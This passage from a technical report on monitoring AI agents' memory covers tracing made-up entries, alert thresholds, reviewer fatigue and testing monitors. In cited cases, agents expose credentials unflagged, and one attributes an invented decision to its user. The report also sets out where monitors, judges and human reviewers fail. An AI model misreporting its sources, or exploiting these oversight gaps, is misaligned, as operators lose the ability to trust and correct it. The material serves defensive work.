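A monitor can also act between a recall and the model's output. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a related problem, in which ordinary stored information leads an agent to violate a safety rule without any attacker. In their example, an assistant at a medical practice retrieves one diabetic patient's records while answering another and includes them in its reply.

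The monitor extracts the people, things and attributes mentioned in the request and in each retrieved item, and measures how well they match. It combines this measure with the search engine's similarity scores, the age of the items and the number of sources to predict whether the model's answer will contain a violation. If it predicts one, the runtime can remove the flagged items, let the model answer without memory or send the case for verification.

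The researchers tested it on two artificial streams of about 4,000 office interactions each, with eight memory designs. They labelled a violation as memory-induced if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The third row below, F1, is calculated from the first two as the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

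| | Medical practice | University registrar |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| F1 | 0.692 | 0.573 |
| Implied precision | about 0.54 | about 0.40 |
| Share of violation labels that a human reviewer upheld | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The monitor found nearly every labelled violation, but about half of its alerts were false even by the study's own labels. Claude Sonnet 3.5 assigned those labels. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that it had caught all 81 real memory-induced violations but had also labelled 80 other cases as violations. If the audited cases resemble the monitor's test cases, multiplying the last two rows gives the share of alerts that point to a real violation, which is about one in three for the medical practice and fewer than one in eight for the registrar.

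The monitor also does not check for fabrication. The judge's instructions were to ignore errors of knowledge, so a wrong backup time would not have counted. In the nearest case in the study, a summary combined one employee's £15,000 severance pay and another's £25,000 into a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000.

A builder could add each retrieved entry's source type and unconfirmed-recall count to the monitor's inputs, but would have to retrain the monitor on labelled fabrications. The count alone would probably not be enough, because in the study a monitor that used only metadata separated safe from unsafe cases less well than one that also read the content.

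The same study suggests that an agent may not notice a problem with its own notes. The researchers gave agents 20 developer tasks in which following a stored workflow note could expose passwords or other credentials. With nothing else in memory, no agent exposed any. After the researchers added 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes, an agent running GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 2 of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and 6 of the 20 on a similar platform, SecLaw. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour in any of the seven combinations of model and platform.

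### Answers that are faithful to a false entry

Many existing tools check the finished answer. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, present a toolkit for detecting contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the context given to a model does not support. Its detector takes three inputs,

x = (c, q, a)

where c is the context, q the question and a the answer. It returns a score, a label and, optionally, the unsupported parts of the answer. A second detector takes only c and q and judges whether the context is sufficient to answer the question. When the toolkit is attached to an agent's memory, c consists of the retrieved entries.

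In the backup example, c contains entry 1, q is the question of when the backup ends, and a is "02:00". The entry supports the answer and is sufficient for the question, so both detectors should pass it. Neither can detect that the agent made up the entry. If the model had instead given the real time from a log that was not in c, the detector should flag the correct answer as unsupported. A more accurate detector would only produce both outcomes more reliably.

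This type of check can still remove other errors. Parchiev and colleagues used it to decide which answers an agent should withhold, with GPT-5.4-mini as the detector and questions from LongMemEval, a long-term memory benchmark.

| Memory system | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy of answers given | Answers withheld | Unfaithful answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 62.4% | 79.3% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
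| Mem0 | 37.8% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| LightMem | 50.2% | 64.5% | 36.4% | 22.1% |

The answers given became more accurate partly because the agent gave far fewer of them. With SimpleMem, the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 62.4 to about 51 per cent. The rates in the last column also don't account for many of the mistakes. With Mem0, 49.0 per cent of the answers given were wrong and 28.7 per cent were unfaithful to the retrieved entries, so at least 20 per cent were wrong but faithful. The benchmark doesn't show how many of these came from false entries, since an entry can also be incomplete or out of date.

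Models tend to repeat a false entry when they have no other information. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer only from a shared memory. When the memory held one false belief and no competing true one, the models asserted the false belief in 97 to 99 per cent of 553 tests, depending on the model family, and all of those answers would have been faithful to memory.

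A competing true entry reduced false answers. In 160 tests with one true and one false belief, the models gave only the false value in 15 per cent and both values in about 29 per cent. With three or more false beliefs beside a true one, they gave only the false value in 42 per cent. The higher rate with more false beliefs is another reason to include derived entries in the count.

SIRIN's detector could help with fabrications if the runtime replaced each retrieved entry in c with the observations that the entry's provenance leads back to. Entry 1 has no such observations, so the answer "02:00" would be unsupported and fail the check. For this, the runtime would need complete parent links and the original evidence.

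## Tracing the values that trigger actions

The third warning signal is an action triggered by a value that the monitor can't trace back to an observation. This signal can appear the first time an agent reads a fabrication, whereas a high recall count takes many tasks to develop. It is also the last chance to catch the fabrication before it does harm.

The runtime makes the check after the model has produced a tool call and before the tool runs:

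1. List the action's arguments and the conditions that had to hold for the agent to take it.
2. Match each of them to a tool result, document, user statement or memory entry that the agent had read.
3. If the match is a memory entry, follow its parent links back to an observation or to the step where the model generated it.
4. Raise an alert if a chain ends in generation, and record the origin as unknown if a link is missing.

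Suppose the user in the backup example had asked the agent to restart the orders database after tonight's backup. The check would give these results.

| Value or condition | What it matches | Where the chain ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orders database | The user's request | User statement | Traced |
| Restart after the backup | The user's request | User statement | Traced |
| 02:15 | Nothing | 02:00 plus 15 minutes | Check both parts |
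| The backup ends at 02:00 | Entries 1, 2 and 3 | Model generation | Alert |
| A margin of 15 minutes | Nothing | The agent's own choice | Exempt |

The time 02:15 occurs nowhere in the log before the call. A monitor that searched only for that string would raise an alert, but it would do the same if the agent had read 02:00 in the job log. To tell these cases apart, it has to work out which facts the value depends on. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) does this in AuthorityFlow, a defence against attackers who manipulate an agent's arguments. For an argument θ, AuthorityFlow identifies the smallest set of facts needed to derive it, and links each fact fᵢ to evidence Eᵢ from a particular passage r:

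r → Eᵢ → fᵢ → θ

With the intermediate facts on record, an agent can't justify a value merely by finding the same string in its context. In the example, θ is 02:15, and the chain breaks because no passage supports the claim that the backup ends at 02:00.

The conditions for an action are easier to miss than its arguments. Suppose the agent had waited until 02:15 and then called a restart tool whose only argument is a database name. That argument would trace to the user's request, but the fabrication would still have determined when the agent acted. A builder can require the agent to state its conditions in a separate field of the call and cite the memory entries they came from. Since the agent may omit a condition, the monitor should also list the unconfirmed entries in the context, at least for actions that are hard to reverse.

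### Exact and normalised matching

Exact matching works well for long identifiers, which rarely coincide by chance, but badly for round numbers. Suppose the agent's tool results mention 20 unrelated jobs, each equally likely to start at any of the 24 full hours. The chance that at least one starts at 02:00 is 1 − (23/24)²⁰, or 57 per cent. The monitor would find 02:00 in a tool result that has nothing to do with the backup. A match should count only if the surrounding text is about the same subject.

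Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sorted correct and wrong tool arguments by whether they matched anything earlier in the task. Their program first looked for the exact text, with safeguards such as not matching 10 to 2010 or 10.5. It then ignored differences in capitals, extra spaces and the way a date or number was written. On ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of tasks that take several tool calls, 747 of 999 wrong values and 462 of 1,639 correct ones matched nothing. An alert on every unmatched value would therefore have caught 75 per cent of the wrong values and falsely flagged 28 per cent of the correct ones. On FinTrace, a benchmark of financial queries, 29 per cent of correct values matched nothing.

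These figures are only a rough guide to fabrications in memory, because the tasks involve no persistent memory and a value counts as wrong if it differs from the benchmark's answer, whatever the reason. The matching was also too loose for a monitor, because it accepted the agent's own earlier calls as sources. For one test, Ma and colleagues selected 167 correct FinTrace values that had first appeared earlier than the text shown to a judge model. Of these, 87 had first appeared in something the agent itself had written. A monitor that finds such a match has to trace the earlier value too.

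The program did not convert units or allow for rounding. Converting units is safe, since 110 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes are the same duration, but rounding can remove a safety margin. If the job log gives an end time of 02:14 and the monitor accepts a match to the nearest half hour, it will approve 02:00, which leaves one minute between the backup and the restart. The monitor should repeat the agent's calculation with the unrounded value, which gives a restart time of 02:29.

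### Matching by a model

A language model can recognise matches that no fixed rule covers, but its judgement depends heavily on the text it is given. Ma and colleagues tested seven models as judges of whether an argument was correct, setting each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of correct values. On ComplexFuncBench, the judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the researchers had cut the text containing the value's source from the input.

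In a controlled test, the researchers hid the source of a correct value and left a wrong value in view. All four judges had an AUROC of at least 0.92 when the source was visible and at most 0.49 when it was hidden, where guessing scores 0.5. When three of the judges were given the full history, they scored at least 0.98. A monitor should therefore search the complete log, since many agents trim old tool results from the context.

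The monitor should not search the history for the proposed value and show the judge the results. When Ma and colleagues did this for 59 wrong values that occurred somewhere in the history, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49, while the fourth and largest accepted two. In the backup example, such a search would return only the agent's own entries.

Their remedy, DEREF, has one model read the full history without seeing the proposed value. This model writes down what the argument should be and where that comes from, or states that the history doesn't settle it. A judge then compares the proposed value with this reference. On ComplexFuncBench, AUROC rose from 0.63–0.79 to 0.83–0.95. For the backup agent, the runtime would again have to leave memory entries out of the history. The first model should then report that nothing gives an end time.

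Writing one reference took about seven seconds on this benchmark, which is acceptable for a nightly restart but slow before every tool call. The judges also tended to follow a reference even after the researchers had replaced its value with a wrong one. Ma and colleagues recommend still sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge. Their largest judge had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may do better.

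### Labels carried through execution

A runtime can avoid much of this matching by labelling each value when it enters the system and keeping the label attached. Security researchers developed the technique for agents to prevent, for instance, text on a web page from determining who receives an email. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), one model plans from the user's request and another reads untrusted data without access to tools. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's interpreter tracks where data came from and enforces a policy before each tool call.

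*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Because the runtime can't tell which part of the context influenced a model's output, one untrusted message makes the whole output untrusted. To keep labels precise, FIDES can store a tool result in a named variable, and the model passes on the name instead of the content. The backup agent could use such a variable to pass the end time from the job log to a tool that adds 15 minutes. The agent wouldn't type a time itself, so the link from the log to the restart would be exact.

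FIDES's labels would not identify a fabrication, however. If everything in the context is trusted, a time that the model makes up is labelled trusted too. A builder would need an additional mark for values that the model wrote itself, stored with each memory entry. If the mark spread through the context the way FIDES's labels do, it would soon be on almost everything. If one entry in ten is unconfirmed and the agent loads 20 at random, the chance that at least one is unconfirmed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, and one is enough to mark every value the model then produces.

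Strict labels also stop agents from finishing legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the agent was not under attack.

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
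| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, the plain agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 50 per cent. In most of the tasks FIDES failed, the policy was working as intended. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41, so it would probably complete more tasks with current models. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework.

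Separate rules for each argument can recover some of the lost tasks. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which lets a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient. On the three strongest of the five models tested, PACT blocked every attack and completed 38 to 46 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* rates CaMeL more favourably, describing its task performance as comparable.

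To find a value's origin, PACT first tries exact matching, then rules for known transformations, and uses a model only for the values that remain. This order is sensible for a monitor too, because it reserves the slowest method for the hardest cases. But on 20 real tools, PACT identified the origin correctly only 77.4 per cent of the time. When the origin is uncertain, Fan and colleagues assign the less trusted label, and a monitor can similarly record the origin as unknown.

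### Values that need no source

Only the inputs to a computed result need sources, so the runtime should repeat the calculation and trace each input, even if the agent used a calculator or a script.

A default value can pass if it matches the default in the tool's specification and the user asked for nothing different. On FC-RewardBench, another benchmark that Ma and colleagues used, 77 per cent of default values were correct, compared with 75 per cent of values that appeared in the request. A fixed rule is better than a model for this check, because the judges accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values visible in the request.

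A fallback needs more careful tracing than a default. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training data for tool-using models, assigns every argument a source and, if that source is unusable, records both the original source and its replacement. A monitor should do the same, so that if the backup agent can't open the job log and uses entry 1 instead, a reviewer can see that it tried the log first.

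Search terms can't have a source in the usual sense, because an agent that searches for "nightly backup end time" is asking a question. A badly chosen term usually only wastes a search. But an argument called "query" may also contain a database command that deletes records, so whether an argument is exempt from needing a source should depend on what the tool can do with it. PACT treats executable queries as commands and handles fields whose purpose is unclear cautiously.

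Values the agent chooses itself, such as the 15-minute margin, can also be exempt, although a builder may want to set a minimum margin for risky operations. An exempt value must not later count as evidence. For example, if the agent searches for "backup 02:00", the log will contain that string, and a careless match could treat the search as the source of the time.

### False values with complete chains

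Of the 999 wrong values on ComplexFuncBench, 252 matched earlier text, so a quarter of the errors would have passed a check that only looked for a match. Wang and colleagues point out that information can influence a decision without justifying it. An agent can copy a real identifier from the wrong record, or start from the right information and convert it incorrectly. In one FC-RewardBench task, the user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon and a model set it for 15:00. The user's message is the obvious source of that time, but it supports 17:00. The largest judge in the study gave 15:00 a 96 per cent probability of being correct and 17:00 only 35 per cent.

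A chain can also appear to end with a person who never said what the entry claims. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes agents he uses at work that save documents for one another in a shared store. While reading one agent's reasoning as it worked, he noticed a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, which couldn't tell where the line had come from, and had it correct the document. Ward attributes the line to an earlier agent's hallucination. He reports that this has happened a few times and that no alert went off, so he caught the error only because he happened to be watching.

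Ward believes that his name made the entry harder to correct because developers largely train models to defer to human decisions. That is plausible, but he did not test the same entry without his name, and models often repeat unattributed false entries too. A false attribution is still especially dangerous for a monitor that accepts the source named in an entry's text. A ranking that puts user confirmation first, such as ישראל חן's, would rate the invented decision as the best-supported entry in the store.

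The defence is to require evidence for any entry that says "the user decided". Such an entry keeps the default source type, model generation, unless the runtime can link it to a message in which that user expresses the decision. If there is no such message, Ward might still have made the decision in a meeting that the log doesn't cover. Only he can say whether he did, so the monitor should ask him before the agent acts.

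## Setting alert thresholds and pricing false alarms

Whether an alert is worth a person's time depends on the memory store as much as on the monitor. The best detector that Liu and Zhao tested on real memory writes, Gemma-4-31B given a list of each entry's obligations, rejected 41 per cent of the 78 unsupported writes and 6.1 per cent of the 313 supported ones. Alerting on every rejection would have produced 32 true alerts and 19 false ones, a precision of 63 per cent.

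Now suppose that only 2 per cent of 10,000 entries are fabrications. The same rates give 82 true alerts and 598 false ones, and precision falls to 12 per cent. The verifier is no worse than before, but it has far more sound entries to misjudge. If s is the share of fabrications, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = sd / (sd + (1 − s)f)

| Fabrications in the store | True alerts per 10,000 entries | False alerts | Precision |
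|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 820 | 488 | 63% |
| 5% | 205 | 580 | 26% |
| 2% | 82 | 598 | 12% |
| 1% | 41 | 604 | 6% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that every unsupported write is a fabrication and that rates from conversations carry over to another agent's store. The rates are uncertain even for conversations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 31 to 52 per cent for detection and 4 to 9 per cent for false alarms. The 2 per cent is also an assumption, and a builder has to estimate the real share for each store.

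Security engineers have faced this problem for decades. According to Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that an intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, but the field still has no clear idea how low. By the formula, for half of its alerts to be true in the memory store with 2 per cent fabrications, the verifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 6.1 to about 0.8 per cent while keeping the same detection rate.

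*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were real attacks. Another 49 per cent correctly matched the rule but had a legitimate business reason. A memory monitor will produce this second kind of alert whenever it correctly finds that a plan has no source.

Precision alone isn't enough to decide which check to use. Without the list of obligations, Gemma would raise 46 true and 284 false alerts in the same store, a precision of 14 per cent, which is slightly better than with the list. Adding the list finds 36 more fabrications but raises 314 more false alerts, about nine for each extra fabrication found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed fabrication is than a false alert.

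### When an intervention pays

Let p be the probability that an entry is a fabrication, given everything the monitor knows. Let C be the cost of a review, B the cost of holding up a sound entry during the review, and L the loss if the agent acts on a false one. Intervening always costs C, and costs B as well if the entry is sound. Doing nothing costs L if the entry is false. Intervening is therefore cheaper on average when

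C + (1 − p)B < pL

which rearranges to

p > (C + B) / (L + B)

The rule assumes that a review always finds the truth. Some fabrications happen to be correct, so L should be the average loss over all fabrications, including harmless ones.

Security analysts in the *SherAgent* (2026) user study needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert, which gives a rough guide to the review cost. An entry with good parent links might take less time. At £60 an hour, a 15-minute review costs £15. The other amounts below are invented.

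| | Giving the backup's end time in a status report | Restarting the database after the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Review, C | £15 | £15 |
| Holding up a sound entry, B | £5 | £20 |
| Acting on a false entry, L | £40 | £5,000 |
| Intervene if p exceeds | 44% | 0.7% |

An entry that raises an alert in the Gemma check has a 12 per cent chance of being a fabrication, so the report should go out and the restart should wait. The restart should wait even without an alert, because 2 per cent of all entries are fabrications, and passing the check only lowers that to 1.3 per cent (118 of the 9,320 entries that raise no alert). The verifier is too weak to clear an entry for an action this serious, so the runtime should hold any such restart that depends on an unconfirmed entry.

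The check can change a decision only when the threshold lies between 1.3 and 12 per cent. With the restart's values for C and B, that corresponds to losses between roughly £270 and £2,700. When the loss is smaller, an alert isn't worth a review, and when it is larger, every unconfirmed entry is worth reviewing. If the runtime can settle the question by opening the job log for a few pence, C and B fall almost to zero and even the status report is worth checking.

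*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies similar losses to a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. Letting through an action that the guard should have blocked counts as a loss of 50, and sending an action to a reviewer counts as a loss of 1, which gives a threshold of 2 per cent. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest loss sent almost everything to the reviewer. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 and notes that a less extreme ratio would give a different answer. A builder should therefore try several values of L to see whether the decision changes.

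### Combining signals

A monitor can raise an alert when any of its signals appears, which misses fewer fabrications, or only when several appear together, which produces fewer alerts. Suppose a high unconfirmed-recall count has a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The table combines this signal with the Gemma check in the store of 10,000 entries and 200 fabrications.

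| Alert when | True alerts | False alerts | Fabrications missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grounding check fails | 82 | 598 | 118 | 12% |
| The recall count is high | 100 | 490 | 100 | 17% |
| Either, with independent errors | 141 | 1,058 | 59 | 12% |
| Both, with independent errors | 41 | 30 | 159 | 58% |
| Either, with overlapping false alarms | 141 | 789 | 59 | 15% |
| Both, with overlapping false alarms | 41 | 299 | 159 | 12% |

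In the last two rows, half of the sound entries that fail the grounding check also have a high count, so requiring both signals produces 300 false alerts. If the signals' errors were independent, multiplying their false-alarm rates would give 0.3 per cent, or only 30 false alerts. Requiring both signals gives no better precision than the grounding check alone, and the monitor finds half as many fabrications.

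The grounding check and the count of unconfirmed recalls are likely to raise false alarms on the same entries, because one missing log can trigger both. If the runtime can't access a backup job's log, for example, a true entry about the backup fails the grounding check for lack of evidence. Without the log, nobody confirms the entry either, so its count rises each time the agent recalls it.

The correct calculation multiplies the odds of a fabrication by d₁/f₁ for the first signal and by d₂/f₂ for the second, with d₂ and f₂ measured only among entries that the first signal flagged. In the overlapping case, d₂ and f₂ are both 50 per cent, so the second factor is 1 and the recall count adds no evidence. The test for a missing source and the tracing of trigger values overlap even more, because both read the same provenance fields and one lost parent link can set off both.

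In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of this kind on real security alerts from eight datasets. They ranked the alerts by five simple features: the severity of the rule, the number of alerts on the same machine, the number of different rules behind those alerts, the rarity of the alert and the irregularity of its timing. A weighted mix had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on datasets not used to set the weights, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. The best single feature was the number of different rules, at 0.87.

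On the dataset with the smallest share of attacks, 43 of the 44 true alerts were in the top tenth of the ranking, but an analyst would have had to read about 920 alerts to find them, at a precision under 5 per cent. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The value of variety also may not carry over to memory, because an attack tends to trigger different rules at each step, whereas the signals for a fabrication often share a cause.

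Ranking works well for alerts that can wait, since a reviewer can start at the top and stop when time runs out. A pending restart requires a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a threshold.

### Logs, tickets and pages

The monitor can log an alert, open a ticket for someone to review later, or page the person on duty while the runtime holds the action. Each response has its own C and B, so each has its own threshold under the cost rule.

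| Grade | Trigger in the backup example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Entry 1 has no source | The monitor marks it as unconfirmed |
| Ticket | Entry 1 reaches five unconfirmed recalls, above the limit for operational settings | A reviewer looks for the end time within a working day |
| Page | The restart time traces back to entry 1 | The runtime holds the restart and contacts the person on duty |

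An alert's grade should depend as much on the stakes as on the probability that the entry is false. An entry that is 40 per cent likely to be false but affects only the wording of a report can stay in the log, while one that is 2 per cent likely to be false may justify a page if the agent is about to delete data because of it.

An alert threshold that works for single entries can produce far too many false alarms when one flag halts a whole task. Suppose a task loads 20 entries, and the runtime halts it if a check with a 6.1 per cent false-alarm rate flags any of them. If the errors are independent, the runtime would halt 72 per cent of tasks in which every entry is sound. Halting only 5 per cent of those tasks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26 per cent per entry.

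False alarms tend to cluster, so the rate per task is worth measuring directly. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this clustering for a probe that flags tool calls likely to leak information. Because the flags bunched together within episodes, the rate per call didn't show how many episodes a monitor would halt. A stricter threshold, set per episode, flagged 0.1 per cent of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but caught only 26 per cent of leaking episodes by their first leak.

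### One case for each root entry

The backup example could generate five alerts: three for writes without a source, one for entry 1's recall count and one for the restart. All five trace back to the same made-up time. If the monitor groups them under their root, the earliest unconfirmed entry in the chain, the reviewer gets one case and checks the job log only once. An entry with several unconfirmed roots belongs in each of their cases, because checking one root leaves the others unchecked.

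Evidence from medicine suggests that repeated alerts take time to read and also make people less likely to act on alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians received in their electronic records. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders repeated one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians were 10 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, and 30 per cent less likely for each additional reminder per patient visit.

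The study was observational, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the effect. Responses to six new reminders did not decline over time, which suggests that the number of uninformative alerts caused the problem, not simply familiarity.

Limiting how often an alert can repeat also reduces alert volume. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, mentions a limit of one alert per client within a set period. A memory monitor should make an exception when the stakes change. If a reviewer has put off the ticket for entry 1 and the agent then schedules a restart based on that entry, the runtime must still page someone.

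### The price of waiting

A higher recall limit reduces false alerts but leaves a fabrication in use for longer. Suppose that each recall has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a serious action and that the alert stops the agent at the recall that reaches the limit. With a limit of five, four recalls happen before the alert, and the chance that at least one leads to a serious action is 19 per cent. With a limit of 20, the chance is 62 per cent.

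The time until someone reads the alert also matters. In the backup example, a limit of five opens a ticket during task 5. If the reviewer reads it the next afternoon and task 6 runs that night, the ticket comes too late to prevent the restart, so the action needs its own check, whatever the state of the ticket.

Collecting more context before scoring an alert also delays the score. Uetz and colleagues got their best ranking by counting alerts both before and after the one being scored, so with a one-hour window the score was available only 30 minutes after the alert. When they used only earlier alerts, mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

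### Tuning a write rule by source

trackr.live's *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session* describes how a practitioner would tune an alert on memory writes, in this case to catch instructions that an attacker has planted. The untuned rule flags entries phrased as instructions, with words such as "always" or "from now on". On a platform with 24,000 to 48,000 writes a day, 10 to 15 per cent of entries might match, which works out at 2,400 to 7,200 alerts a day. Most would be preferences that users wanted the agent to remember. The post then restricts the rule to content from tool outputs and retrieved documents, which it expects to leave a number that a person could review.

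The arithmetic is right, but the volumes are labeled as illustrative and come with no measured rates from before or after the change. The filter would also miss nearly all fabrications, because it keeps only tool outputs and documents, while entries that an agent makes up have the source type "model generation". A monitor for fabrications should instead keep generated entries and drop exact copies that the runtime has verified. Splitting a noisy rule's alerts by source type, reviewing a sample from each, and setting a separate limit for each type is still a useful general method.

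The post also recommends logging each recall and looking for entries that repeatedly come before unusual actions. The restriction to unusual actions matters because ordinary work can also involve recalling an entry and then sending a message. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a simpler detector that flagged any recall followed by a sent message. In its preregistered study of 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the agent's task was to recall some context and email a status update to its team. The detector could not distinguish these updates from an attack because they differed only in the recipient's address, which it ignored. An earlier false-alarm rate for the detector did not reveal this problem because it was measured in sessions with poisoned memories instead of ordinary work.

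Tuning usually produces a list of exceptions. According to trackr.live, this list can be expected to grow for a few weeks and then stabilise. But in one large collection of security rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times over nine years and withdrew them only 304 times. They estimate that 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique. Every exception in a memory monitor should therefore have an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

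### Alert fatigue

A true alert doesn't help if the reviewer dismisses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

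Anthropic sells the classifier and published the study to explain why it was becoming the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where deleting a file would have done them no harm. In a different experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40 per cent. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but neither result supports assuming that a person will reliably catch errors.

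The cost rule can take this into account. If reviewers recognise only a share h of the false entries they see, a review prevents hL instead of L, and the condition becomes

p > (C + B) / (hL + B)

When h is 13.6 per cent, the threshold for the database restart rises from 0.7 to 5 per cent, and reviewers still miss most of the fabrications that reach them. Lowering an alert threshold can therefore defeat its purpose if the additional alerts reduce h.

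Turan simulated this effect with a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 cases and then becomes steadily less so. When the guard sent every action to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show how quickly real people tire or what the best rate is. But it suggests caution about designs such as GovMem, which sent more than two thirds of its candidates to a person.

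Reviewing the 680 alerts in the store with 2 per cent fabrications would take 170 hours at 15 minutes each, or about two hours for every fabrication found. If nobody has that much time, some alerts will go unread or users will turn alerts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Eighty of those involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little to judge the action. A useful alert about entry 1 would include the claim, the fact that its source is missing, the pending restart and where to find the backup log.

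An operator can look for signs of fatigue in the monitor's records. One measure, defined in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time. Neither measure proves fatigue, since disagreement also falls when the agent improves. A high override rate doesn't prove it either. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that clinicians at two large medical centres overrode 83.3 per cent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013, but some of those overrides were surely correct. To tell tired reviewers from bad alerts, an operator has to include some cases with known answers among the alerts.

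### Testing the monitor

Reviewing a monitor's alerts shows its precision but not what it missed. Three methods together can provide the rates of both false alarms and misses.

Replaying old logs is the easiest way to estimate how often a monitor will raise false alarms at different thresholds. The builder runs the monitor over past events in order, at several thresholds, and counts the alerts at each. At every step the monitor must see only what the log contained at that time, because later confirmations would make it look better than it was. If people then label the alerts, the false-alarm rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of sound entries in the period. The logs should come from ordinary traffic of the agent being monitored.

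A tester can measure the detection rate by planting false entries, such as an end time for a backup job that doesn't exist, preferably in a copy of the store. In a live store, the runtime should keep the list of planted entries where the model can't read it, refuse any action that depends on one, and delete them afterwards along with every entry derived from them. Planted entries have to go through the normal write path, or they will test the recall and action checks but not the check for a source.

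Entries that a person invents may be easier or harder to detect than the agent's own fabrications, so a more realistic way to create test entries is to copy an old session, remove every line that gives the backup's end time, and have the agent write its note again. If the note still gives an end time, the agent has made it up. The number of test entries matters because a monitor that catches all 30 could still be missing one in ten fabrications overall.

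Planted cases don't show how common fabrications are. For each part of its benchmark, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors on 50 cases that warrant telling the user something and 50 that don't. This gives the rates of missed cases and false alarms, but precision on an even mix will be far higher than in a memory store where fabrications are rare.

To estimate how many fabrications the monitor misses, reviewers have to check a random sample of entries that raised no alert. In the store with 200 fabrications, 1.3 per cent of these entries are false, so a sample of 300 would contain about four. If reviewers found exactly four, the estimated number missed would be about 124, with a 95 per cent interval from about 50 to 315. If the monitor had found 82, the corresponding interval for its detection rate would be 21 to 63 per cent. Sampling more heavily among entries that lead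 to serious actions makes better use of reviewers' time, provided that the estimate weights each sampled entry by the inverse of its chance of selection. Entries whose source reviewers can't establish need a separate category, or the estimate will depend on a guess.

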